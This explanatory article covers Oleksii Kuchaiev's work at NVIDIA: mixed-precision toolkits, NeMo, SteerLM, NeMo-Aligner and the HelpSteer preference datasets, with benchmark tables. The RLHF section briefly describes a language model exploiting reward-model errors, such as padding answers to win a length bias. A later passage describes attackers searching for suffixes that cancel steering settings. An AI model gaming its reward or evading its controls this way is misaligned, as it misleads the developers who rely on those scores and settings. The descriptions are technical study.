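# Oleksii Kuchaiev's work at NVIDIA on open alignment software and preference data

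## Who is Oleksii Kuchaiev, and what does his work try to make easier?

Oleksii Kuchaiev is an applied researcher at NVIDIA, the American company whose chips most AI developers use to train their models. His teams there have published software, datasets of human feedback and reward models (models that score responses). Other developers can use these to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant.

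A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Post-training is all the later training meant to make the model follow instructions, reason or behave as its developers want. NVIDIA's papers often call this work "alignment", in the practical sense of making responses more helpful and safer. Kuchaiev has mostly worked on tools and data for post-training. Before that he built tools for speech recognition and translation, and some of that software carried over into his post-training work.

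### Career

Kuchaiev earned a PhD in information and computer science at the University of California, Irvine, and did applied research at Microsoft and Apple before joining NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's author page, *Oleksii Kuchaiev*. The CSAuthors bibliography *Oleksii Kuchaiev* begins in 2009 with work on protein-interaction networks, in which each node is a protein and each edge joins two proteins that interact. Experiments that detect these interactions produce errors, and one of the 2009 papers offers a geometric method for removing those errors. A 2011 paper aligns the networks of yeast and humans to find large regions that resemble each other. That year, he and his co-authors also published GraphCrunch 2, a software tool for modelling, aligning and clustering networks.

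NVIDIA's author page describes Kuchaiev as a senior applied scientist in its AI Applications group, working on speech recognition and language processing. That title is probably out of date, since the newest post listed there announces version 1.0 of a speech and language toolkit. The company's recent model reports don't include his job title, but they give a better idea of his position. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on one of NVIDIA's open language models, lists him among 22 people under "Leadership". In November 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), on a small conversational model that NVIDIA built from Google's Gemma 4, listed him among more than a hundred contributors without giving their roles.

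### OpenSeq2Seq and NeMo

His first NVIDIA toolkit was OpenSeq2Seq, free software for models that turn one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a German one or a recording into a transcript. Its main purpose was to shorten training.

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices. In 2018, the standard format used 32 bits for each number. A 16-bit format takes half the memory, and NVIDIA's Volta chips had special circuits called Tensor Cores that multiplied 16-bit matrices much faster. But very small numbers turn into zeros in 16 bits, and gradients, which the software uses to correct each weight in the network, are often that small.

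Paulius Micikevicius and colleagues, including Kuchaiev, published two remedies in 2017. Kuchaiev, Ginsburg and colleagues built both into the toolkit, as described in *Mixed-Precision Training for NLP and Speech Recognition with OpenSeq2Seq* (2018). The software multiplies the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by a scaling factor, readjusted at each step, so that the resulting gradients are large enough to represent in 16 bits. It also keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, applies each correction to that copy, and converts the result back to 16 bits for the next step. Without the master copy, many small corrections would be lost in rounding. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero, can run into the same problem because it multiplies weights that are already small by a coefficient of perhaps 0.0001, so the toolkit applies it only to the 32-bit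 copy. Users could turn all this on by changing one setting in a configuration file.

Tensor Cores offered up to 12 times the peak training speed of the previous generation of chips working in 32 bits, but the gains in practice were smaller. For translation, memory use fell to about 55% and training ran 1.5 to 2.7 times faster. Speech recognition ran 3.6 times faster, and a speech synthesis model 1.6 times. Kuchaiev and colleagues also reported no loss of accuracy, but they gave less evidence for this than for the speed gains. They plotted training curves for one translation model and one speech model in both formats, and the curves matched closely. Their tables of final scores cover only the mixed-precision models.

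OpenSeq2Seq also spread training over several GPUs, the processors that NVIDIA makes. Under data parallelism, each GPU runs a copy of the model on its own share of the examples, and the GPUs then pool their gradients. This communication takes time, so the speed-up is less than the number of GPUs. The paper gives a scaling factor of 0.7 for one translation model and nearly 0.875 for another, where 0.875 means that eight GPUs do the work of seven. A year later, the paper on a competing toolkit, *fairseq* (2019), cited OpenSeq2Seq for its reference implementations of fast distributed and mixed-precision training.

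NeMo, short for Neural Modules, addressed a different problem, the time developers lose when they connect parts of models written by different people. Deep learning software passes data around as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several axes. An ordinary tensor doesn't record what each axis stands for. In *NeMo*, Kuchaiev, Li and colleagues (2019) give the example of an encoder that outputs data in the order time, batch, channel, feeding a decoder that expects batch, time, channel. If the sizes happen to be compatible, the program runs without an error, but the model never learns properly and a developer has to work out why.

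NeMo addressed this by giving a type to each input and output of a neural module, which is a block such as an encoder, a decoder or a loss function. The type specifies the meaning, order and size of the axes. One type can be a special case of another, so an input declared as an "embedding" (a list of numbers that represents some item) accepts a "word embedding", but an input declared as a "word embedding" rejects a general embedding. The developer creates the modules, connects them into a graph and then calls an action such as "train". NeMo checks the types while the developer is connecting the modules, before any computation starts. In the example above, it reports an error that identifies the swapped axes.

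The same design lets developers exchange parts. In one demonstration, Kuchaiev and colleagues kept a speech recogniser's data loader and encoder but replaced its decoder and loss function, adding a small connector to make the dimensions of the old and new parts fit. NeMo also handled mixed precision and multi-GPU training. A translation model built with it reached a respectable score after about 15 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs, which Kuchaiev and colleagues offer as evidence that the extra layer of software did not slow training down. The paper does not measure whether the types save developers time. The checks also depend on developers declaring types properly. NeMo has a "root" type that accepts any tensor, and a developer who uses it everywhere gets no protection.

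For the next few years, Kuchaiev's publications stayed close to NeMo's original purpose. He co-wrote papers on the speech recognition models Jasper (2019) and QuartzNet (2020), a dataset of 5,000 hours of transcribed financial audio, and NVIDIA's translation entries for research competitions in 2021 and 2022. His publications shifted to large language models in 2023, and by 2025 nearly every title in his bibliography concerned reward models, human feedback or reinforcement learning. NeMo changed too, and NVIDIA's *Overview* of the software now describes a framework for generative AI in general and directs users who work with language models to separate documentation.

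### How a model learns from human judgments

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. Answer A is short: yes, cool it quickly, freeze it the same day and reheat it until it steams. Answer B is warmer and longer: rice freezes beautifully, and the pot should stand on the counter overnight to cool first. Answer B is pleasant to read, but following it could make somebody ill.

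Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. The developer supplies the question with answer A, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each successive word of A. The examples can come from people or another model. SFT is usually the first step because it gets the model to answer questions at all. But the examples include only good answers, so nothing in this training indicates that B is worse than A, or why.

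Preference data supply that comparison. A person reads both answers and either chooses one or rates each on a scale. A reward model then learns to predict such judgments, so that it can score answers that no person has read. Developers typically make one by taking the SFT model and adding a final layer that outputs a single number. For choices between two answers the standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If the reward model gives the answers scores r(A) and r(B), the formula sets the probability that a person prefers A at

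P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Scores of 2 for A and 0.5 for B give about 0.82. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a Bradley-Terry score means little by itself. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities.

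In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes its own answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most early RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the algorithm.

A reward model is only an approximation of human judgment, however, and the training will find its errors. If annotators often preferred longer answers, the reward model may have learned to favour length, and the language model will then pad its advice about rice. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, a paper on NVIDIA's software for this kind of training, describe the usual safeguard against such "blind spots". It is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let p be the probability that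 the model in training gives to an answer, and q the probability that the original SFT model gave to it. The training then maximises

r(answer) − β · ln(p / q),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become eight times as likely as it was under the SFT model loses about 2.1β points. The model can still change its behaviour, but only where the reward is worth the cost. With β too low, the model exploits the reward model's mistakes; with β too high, it hardly learns.

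Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It trains on the pair itself and minimises

−ln σ( β · [ln(p(A) / q(A)) − ln(p(B) / q(B))] ),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). At the start p equals q for both answers and the bracket is zero. The loss falls as A gains probability relative to B, compared with where both started, and the frozen starting model does the job that the KL penalty does in RLHF. DPO is simpler to run, because the model does not have to write new answers during training. That also limits it: it learns from the pairs in the dataset and gets no score for whatever else it might now write. And since the formula rewards only the gap, the probability of the good answer can fall during training, provided that the bad answer's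 falls faster.

### The obstacles in 2023

By 2023, published results had shown that training on feedback beat supervised fine-tuning alone, but few organisations could do it well. Shen and colleagues call the pipelines for this training "notoriously challenging to get right" and say that the difficulty kept them from being widely used outside well-resourced organisations.

PPO needs four models at once: the language model in training, a frozen copy of the SFT model that supplies q for the KL penalty, a reward model that scores the answers, and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. PPO uses this estimate to measure whether an answer did better or worse than expected. The language model and the critic both keep learning throughout. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so four of them fill seven 80-gigabyte GPUs, before counting gradients.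 The models also have to exchange answers and scores at every step, and the language model has to generate text during training, which training software is poorly suited to do. Open RLHF tools already existed, including Hugging Face's TRL and Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat. Shen and colleagues praise their features and ease of use, and set out to improve on their speed and scale.

The other obstacle was data. The companies with the strongest chatbots kept their human judgments private, and the open collections varied in quality. A developer could instead have a commercial model write or judge the answers, but the provider's terms might restrict how the result could be used. Better software could not make up for poor judgments. If half the annotators choose the friendly answer about rice, the reward model learns to value friendliness as much as food safety, and RLHF then trains the chatbot to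 do the same.

### Who wrote what

Kuchaiev is the first author of the OpenSeq2Seq and NeMo papers and usually the last author on the later work. He is last on SteerLM (2023), a training method that uses ratings of separate qualities of a response, whose first author is Yi Dong. He is also last on NeMo-Aligner, after Gerald Shen and eleven others, and on HelpSteer2 (2024), a dataset of human ratings whose first author is Zhilin Wang. He is neither first nor last on its sequel, HelpSteer2-Preference.

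By custom, the first author of a machine learning paper has usually done the largest share of the work, and the last is often the senior person who led the group. Author order doesn't show who had which idea, but the custom fits the "Leadership" heading in the Nemotron 3 Nano report and is a good reason to credit the later results to Dong, Shen, Wang and their colleagues. The teams overlap a good deal. Wang and Dong, for example, both co-wrote NeMo-Aligner, which builds on the 2019 NeMo toolkit.

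## How do SteerLM and NeMo-Aligner train a model on human feedback?

SteerLM trains a model to imitate responses labelled with ratings, without reinforcement learning. NeMo-Aligner is a toolkit that makes reinforcement learning run faster on large clusters. It also supports SteerLM and DPO, which allowed Kuchaiev's colleagues to compare all of these methods on one base model in 2024.

### Training on rated responses

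*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a model with each response's ratings placed next to the prompt, so the model learns which kind of response goes with which ratings. This lets it learn from bad answers, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes little use of.

For the question about freezing cooked rice, the short, safe answer might be labeled "helpfulness:4,verbosity:1", and the friendly but dangerous one "helpfulness:1,verbosity:3". The model trains on both. A user who wants a good answer of medium length adds "helpfulness:4,verbosity:2" to the question, and the model writes the sort of answer that had similar labels in training.

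The labels come from an attribute predictor, which is trained first. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which contributors had rated each response on 13 attributes. They kept seven, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and dropped attributes such as hate speech, which they always wanted at zero. They then converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. Given a prompt and a response, the predictor outputs a string such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

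The predictor then labels the training data. This let Dong and colleagues add 348,600 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has no attribute ratings. They also replaced the human ratings in Open Assistant with the predictor's. Human ratings are noisy because some people rate more strictly than others and some misread the instructions. A model trained on everyone's ratings evens out some of this noise.

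The third step is attribute-conditioned fine-tuning, which minimises

−Σ ln P(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, v is the string of ratings and yₜ is each successive piece of the response. Without v, this would be the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning. The data are ready before training begins, so no model has to generate text during it.

The last step, bootstrapping, uses generated text. The model answers the training prompts with quality set to 9, the predictor rates the answers, and a second round of fine-tuning uses the answers with those ratings. An answer generated with quality set to 9 but rated 5 enters the training data as a 5.

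*HelpSteer* (2023) later applied the method to Llama 2 70B, put all ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, and dropped the predictor that wrote its ratings as text.

### The first comparison with RLHF

Dong and colleagues tested a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model on the Vicuna benchmark, 80 standalone questions on subjects from history to coding. GPT-4 compared each answer with ChatGPT 3.5's and gave both a score from 1 to 10. SteerLM's total score was 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's. Guanaco 65B, which had only supervised fine-tuning, reached 102.4%, and the Open Assistant project's RLHF model, built from LLaMA 30B, reached 94.2%. Twelve volunteers then ranked the top three models' answers without knowing which model wrote which answer. Their rankings imply that SteerLM would win 59% of the time against ChatGPT 3.5, though the 95% intervals of the two models' ratings overlap widely.

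This is weak evidence for comparing SteerLM with RLHF, because nobody trained the same base model both ways. The 43B model was NVIDIA's own, and OpenAI had not published how it trained ChatGPT 3.5. SteerLM's answers also averaged 1,906 characters, against 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The results do show that training a model to imitate answers labelled with ratings could produce a chatbot about as good as well-known RLHF models of 2023.

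The paper's ablation, which adds the parts of the method one at a time, shows that most of the gain came from training the model with ratings of each response's quality. The 43B model scored 79.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's total after fine-tuning on Open Assistant without ratings. Adding the human ratings raised this to 96.2%. Keeping only the 3,400 best-rated samples gave 98.1%, and switching to the predictor's ratings gave 102.7%. The extra conversations added one point, and bootstrapping added half a point.

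### Do the settings work?

To test the toxicity setting, Dong and colleagues gave the model 100 prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the responses from 0 to 1. The average score rose with the setting, but only from 0.063 at 0 to 0.104 at 9. They tested humour on only two prompts. With humour at 6 or lower, the model answered a request for a joke by saying that it didn't know any. At 9, its suggestion for a good way to spend a day was "By spending it with you, of course!"

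A toxicity setting is risky if any user can turn it up. Dong and colleagues wanted it for game characters and red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it), and suggested that developers lock such attributes for everyone else. They argued that developers should explicitly control a model's values instead of receiving a fixed set.

Two outside groups have since tried the method, with less success. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) tested whether labels work better as words than as numbers. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on labels such as "Harmless and very helpful", and trained a SteerLM version on the same judgments written as "harmful:0,helpful:2". The share of responses in the best category rose by 49% with the word labels. The SteerLM version became less harmful mainly by refusing questions or giving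 unrelated answers, which made it less helpful. When asked what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, it replied several times over that the sister was not a person living in the world. Its perplexity, which rises as text becomes less probable under a language model, also grew very large.

This experiment did not quite follow NVIDIA's recipe. GPT-3.5 supplied the labels instead of a trained predictor, and the model went through 20 rounds of writing responses and training on them, whereas Dong and colleagues used one large round and an optional extra one. The experiment is good evidence that words worked better than numbers in that particular loop on a small model, but weaker evidence about SteerLM at 43 or 70 billion parameters.

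Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, tested how easily an attacker can override the settings. Their own model, Mancelle-3B, learns during pretraining to receive its settings through a separate channel that text in the prompt can't change. For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B to follow a SteerLM-style list of features and levels in its prompt. This version's steering was weaker than Mancelle-3B's. It was also easier to disrupt: when a language model searched for suffixes that would cancel the steering, the SteerLM version kept 73% of its effect, while Mancelle-3B kept about 90%. The test covered topics and styles rather than helpfulness ratings, but those ratings also sit in the prompt, where other text can interfere with them.

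### SteerLM 2.0

The original method also has a weakness even in ordinary use. Training teaches the model to imitate responses that have certain ratings, but the loss does not measure whether the model's own responses match the ratings a user requests. Bootstrapping comes closest, since the predictor rates the model's own answers. But if an answer falls short of the requested ratings, bootstrapping only relabels it, and does not directly make the model less likely to give that answer to the same request again.

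Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, proposed SteerLM 2.0 to fix this. They began by working out what an ideal SteerLM model would do. For a prompt x and requested ratings a, it would write each response y with probability

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x).

P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary SFT model writes y without any requested ratings. P(a | x, y) is the probability that y would receive the ratings a. The formula is Bayes' rule without its denominator, which is the same for every response to a given request. The SFT model may be quite likely to write the dangerous answer about rice, but that answer is unlikely to earn a 4 for helpfulness, so the ideal model rarely writes it when a user requests a 4.

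Wang and colleagues used a reward model that outputs a single number for each attribute, but the formula requires a probability. They therefore rescaled the number to r, between 0 and 1, and used a Beta distribution with α = 24r and β = 24 − α. A predicted rating of 3 out of 4 becomes r = 0.75, and the distribution peaks near that value. The sum α + β = 24 sets the width of the peak, and they chose it to match the ratings in the training data.

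Nobody can calculate the ideal probability of every possible response, so the training uses samples. The original SteerLM model, here Q₀, writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and each response gets a weight:

w = P(a | x, y) · P(y | x) / Q₀(y | a, x).

Dividing by Q₀ corrects for the fact that its favourite responses turn up more often in the sample. Each response also gets a baseline, b = Q(y | a, x) / Q₀(y | a, x), where Q is the model in training. The software scales the weights for each prompt so that they add up to 1, giving w′, and does the same with the baselines, giving b′. The update is then

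Σ (w′ − b′) · ∇ ln Q(y | a, x),

where ∇ ln Q is the direction in which the model's weights must move to make a response more likely.

Suppose Q₀ has written only two responses, the safe answer with a raw weight of 3 and the dangerous one with a raw weight of 1. The weights scale to 0.75 and 0.25. Q starts as a copy of Q₀, so both baselines start at 0.5. Training pushes the safe answer up and the dangerous one down, each with an initial strength of 0.25, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the two answers would push both up. The pushing stops once the odds of the safe answer against the dangerous one have tripled, because the baselines have then reached 0.75 and 0.25.

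The weights are relative, so if all ten responses to a prompt are poor, training still favors the least poor one. Wang and colleagues ran the procedure twice, taking the second set of samples from the improved model. Throughout, they set helpfulness, correctness and coherence to 4, and complexity and verbosity to 2. Because they used only this setting, their benchmarks measure how good the responses are but don't show whether the model follows a request for a different setting, such as verbosity 1, more closely than before.

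### SteerLM, DPO and PPO on the same model

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 70B, which removes the main weakness of the 2023 comparison. They first fine-tuned the model on Daring Anteater, a new set of 100,000 conversations. Models, mainly Mixtral-8x7B and an early version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, generated about 93% of the set. The rest came from existing datasets on subjects such as mathematics, science and coding.

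Wang and colleagues started both DPO and PPO from this SFT model. For DPO, they trained it on 7,221 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset, with the more helpful response in each pair as the preferred one. For iterative DPO, they then had the model write ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained it on the best and worst of each ten. They chose these by combining the reward model's ratings into one score, 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, which they also used as the reward in PPO. For SteerLM, they used the reward model to label the conversations in Daring Anteater, then trained a model on the labelled conversations.

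| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Open Assistant | 6.75 | 0.5137 | 13.94 | 9.8 |
| SteerLM on Open Assistant | 7.44 | 0.5713 | 20.87 | 19.2 |
| SFT on Daring Anteater | 7.96 | 0.6025 | 32.87 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.6321 | 30.70 | 41.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.6328 | 29.17 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.5629 | 33.17 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.5919 | 31.10 | 39.3 |
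| SteerLM 2.0 (second round) | 8.28 | 0.5913 | 29.93 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct (Meta) | 8.16 | 0.6181 | 34.40 | 41.1 |

Each of the three methods led on at least one benchmark. SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to complex requests and follow-up questions out of ten. Iterative DPO led on Arena Hard, which consists largely of difficult coding problems, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true statements over common falsehoods. PPO led on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of mostly simple requests, but it lowered the TruthfulQA score from 0.6025 to 0.5629. Wang and colleagues suspect that the prompts used for PPO included too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

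Most of these differences are small. On Arena Hard, the 95% intervals for iterative DPO (40.4 to 44.9) and the SFT model (37.3 to 42.0) overlap. PPO's lead over the SFT model on AlpacaEval is 0.3 points, and the standard error is about 1.4. Wang and colleagues give no error bars for MT-Bench, but Shen and colleagues treat a difference of 0.11 as noise, and SteerLM and SteerLM 2.0 differ by the same amount. MT-Bench scores were also used to help choose which version of each model to keep, which probably inflates the reported scores a little.

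The choice of SFT data mattered more than the choice of method. Before any training on feedback, switching from Open Assistant to Daring Anteater raised the MT-Bench score by 1.21 points and the Arena Hard score by almost 30. The best method then added 0.32 and 2.9 points, respectively. Training on feedback helped more when the SFT data was weaker: SteerLM gained 0.69 points on MT-Bench with Open Assistant and 0.21 with Daring Anteater. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mixed quality of Open Assistant, which has more bad responses that can be identified through ratings.

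They also point out that they roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct with about 1% as much post-training data. The comparison is fair for the amount of human feedback, but much of Daring Anteater's quality came from a 340-billion-parameter model that had already gone through its own post-training.

### Making PPO fast

NeMo-Aligner splits PPO's four models into two jobs, which can run on separate clusters. One job holds the language model being trained and its frozen SFT copy. The other holds the reward model and the critic, which starts as a copy of the reward model. The two models in each job differ only in their weights, so the software keeps one set of weights in CPU memory and swaps it onto the GPUs when needed.

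The first job sends its responses to the second for scoring and continues without waiting for the results. Shen and colleagues advise giving each job enough GPUs that scoring the responses takes about as long as writing them. In their main test, the first job waited only about 0.01 seconds per step.

Generating the responses takes most of the training time. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through the whole network, whereas training software is built to process long texts at once. NeMo-Aligner therefore generates the responses with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running finished models quickly, which compiles the model into an optimised program called an engine. Recompiling the model after every training step would be slow, so NeMo-Aligner loads the new weights into the existing engine. The model's layers are split across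 machines during training, but if memory allows, NeMo-Aligner puts all of them on each machine to generate responses, which reduces traffic between machines.

Shen and colleagues timed all this on Llama 3 70B with 96 H100 GPUs. A step with 128 responses took 53.7 seconds, 35.8 of them spent on writing. They then removed one feature at a time:

| Feature removed | Seconds per step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
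| None | 53.7 | 1.00× |
| Requests without waiting | 82.8 | 1.54× |
| Loading weights into the existing engine | 169.0 | 3.15× |
| Rearranging the model for writing | 207.6 | 3.87× |
| TensorRT-LLM | 372.2 | 6.93× |

The PPO model in the 2024 comparison trained for 64 steps, which takes just under an hour at these speeds, or more than six and a half hours without TensorRT-LLM. The slowdowns come from comparing NeMo-Aligner with reduced versions of itself, so they don't show how much faster it was than TRL or DeepSpeed-Chat.

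Doubling the number of machines made each step 1.80 times faster. The speedup was less than twofold because some tasks, such as loading new weights into the engine, take almost as long with more machines. Shen and colleagues also ran PPO on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model at the time, with 1,008 GPUs. Each step took 164.6 seconds. Writing responses took 140.1 seconds of that, partly because the model was too big for one machine and had to pass data between several machines for every token. They report the speed of this run but no benchmark score for the resulting model.

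For developers with fewer GPUs, NeMo-Aligner supports low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. LoRA reduced the minimum for SteerLM training of Llama 2 70B from 32 GPUs to 8, and made training five times faster on the same hardware. The model trained with LoRA scored 7.43 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.54 for full training.

### From NeMo-Aligner to NeMo RL

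NVIDIA stopped maintaining NeMo-Aligner on 15 May 2025 and made the code read-only that November, according to its repository page. Developers can still download and use it under its Apache 2.0 licence, but the page directs them to a newer library, NeMo RL.

The change was part of a wider reorganisation in which NVIDIA split the old NeMo framework into separate libraries. NVIDIA says the framework was too large for users to find what they needed and its standard training loop was hard to customise. NeMo RL works directly with models in the format used by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Its first release relied on PyTorch's own tools for spreading a model over many GPUs. These were far too slow for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so NVIDIA added Megatron-Core, the successor to the training software that NeMo-Aligner had used.

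The methods changed as well. NVIDIA's list of algorithms for NeMo RL includes DPO, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, but not SteerLM or PPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is similar to PPO but needs no critic, because it compares each response's reward with the average reward for several responses to the same prompt. NVIDIA used NeMo RL to train Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super. The library's sample experiments for DPO and reward models use HelpSteer3, a successor to the data used for SteerLM 2.0.

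Generating responses is still a bottleneck. In November 2026, NVIDIA published one post on speeding it up and another on moving new weights from the training software to the software that generates the responses.

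## What do the HelpSteer datasets record, and which reward models learn best from them?

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 record ratings of single responses. Later releases add written criticism, edited responses and choices between two responses. In 2024, reward models trained on ratings and on choices did about equally well on the standard benchmark, and a model trained on both did slightly better. Harder tests in 2025 showed that long responses, heavy formatting and stray nonsense could mislead the top models on that benchmark.

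### Five ratings for every response

A choice between two answers doesn't record the reasons for it, which makes it easier for a reward model to learn to favour length. The first *HelpSteer* dataset therefore split helpfulness into parts. Scale AI, a data annotation company, engaged about 200 people in the United States, who rated 37,120 responses to 10,459 prompts. They gave each response a number from 0 to 4 for each of five attributes:

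- helpfulness, the overall quality of the response
- correctness, which covers both factual errors and missing information
- coherence, meaning clarity and consistency
- complexity, from words a child understands to the language of a specialist
- verbosity, the amount of detail relative to what the prompt calls for

A higher number is not necessarily better for complexity and verbosity. Together, the other four ratings explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness.

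HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. More than 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues kept only the users' messages, to avoid licence restrictions on ChatGPT's answers. NVIDIA's own models wrote 86% of the new responses. The roughly 1,000 annotators were all US-based English speakers without coding expertise, so the dataset leaves out other languages and programming.

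In the first HelpSteer dataset, one person rated each response. In HelpSteer2, at least three people did, and two more were added if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best, and removed about 10% of the samples because even those three differed too much. Scale AI also removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. In all, about half of the annotations were discarded.

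Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.791. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the weighting counts large disagreements more than small ones. Part of the rise came from clearer instructions, and part is an automatic result of deleting the ratings that disagreed. This filter removes careless work, but also questions on which sensible people differ. Agreement on coherence and complexity stayed at about 0.43 even after filtering.

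Two of the five ratings, correctness and helpfulness, measure almost the same thing in HelpSteer2, where their correlation is 0.94. Verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06, down from 0.26 in the first dataset), which should make a reward model less likely to score a response higher just because it is long.

Safety is not one of the five attributes. The HelpSteer2 guidelines included a pass-or-fail safety check, and annotators also had instructions to flag unsafe content, but the released ratings leave out the safety result. One example in the guidelines is an answer that blames eczema on a tainted soul, which gets 0 for correctness, 3 for coherence and a fail for safety. The dangerous answer about rice would lose points for correctness, but none of its ratings would indicate that it could make someone ill.

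### One base model, four datasets

Wang and colleagues used the ratings to train regression reward models. They added a layer to Llama 3 70B that outputs five numbers, and trained the model to reduce the squared difference between those numbers and the human ratings. For comparison, they trained the same base model on three older datasets.

They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model gets a task right if it gives the better response the higher score. Guessing would get half of them right. The tasks fall into four categories, and the overall score is the average of the four category scores. The Chat-Hard category pairs a good response with an excellent one. In the Safety category, the better response to an unsafe request is a refusal.

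| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

HelpSteer2's largest advantage was on Chat-Hard, where models trained on older data did only a little better than guessing. It brought no gain on the easy Chat tasks. This pattern is consistent with the care taken over the ratings, since telling good responses from excellent ones requires finer judgment than telling good from bad. The Safety score is more surprising, but Wang and colleagues suggest that helpful responses also tend to be safe.

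The comparison favours HelpSteer2 somewhat. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate on their own data and used the same settings for the other datasets. They also combined the five predicted ratings with weights that worked well on RewardBench's prompts. These choices are unlikely to account for a lead of almost ten points.

NVIDIA raised the score further by training a larger base model on the same HelpSteer2 ratings. This model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, reached 92.0 and led the RewardBench leaderboard on 12 June 2024. That score excludes an optional fifth category, Prior Sets, made from the test sets of older preference datasets. The model scored 67.4 in that category, against 78.2 for a model from Cohere. Wang and colleagues excluded the category because they suspected errors in its labels and because many rival models had been trained on data from the same sources.

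### Ratings or choices?

Regression models learn from ratings and Bradley-Terry models from choices between responses, so comparing them fairly requires both kinds of judgment on the same responses. No public dataset offered both until *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released choices to accompany HelpSteer2's ratings. After rating the two responses to a prompt, annotators had also chosen the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie. After similar filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

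The choices record preferences that the helpfulness ratings miss. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model ignores how strong a preference is. Wang and colleagues compared it with two versions that use this information. Let Δ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and let m be the strength of the preference, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The losses are:

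- regular: −ln σ(Δ)
- margin: −ln σ(Δ − m)
- scaled: −m · ln σ(Δ)

Suppose an annotator marks the safe answer about rice as much better, so m = 3. The table shows the loss when the reward model scores the safe answer one point higher than the other answer, and when the safe answer scores three points lower.

| Δ | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

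With Δ = 1, the reward model ranks the two responses correctly, but the margin loss is still high because the gap is smaller than 3. There is no particular reason for a strength of 3 to equal three points of reward. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which has the same effect as showing the model a strong preference three times. It keeps the loss modest for correct predictions and penalises serious mistakes most.

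They trained all the versions from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with ExPO | 94.1 |

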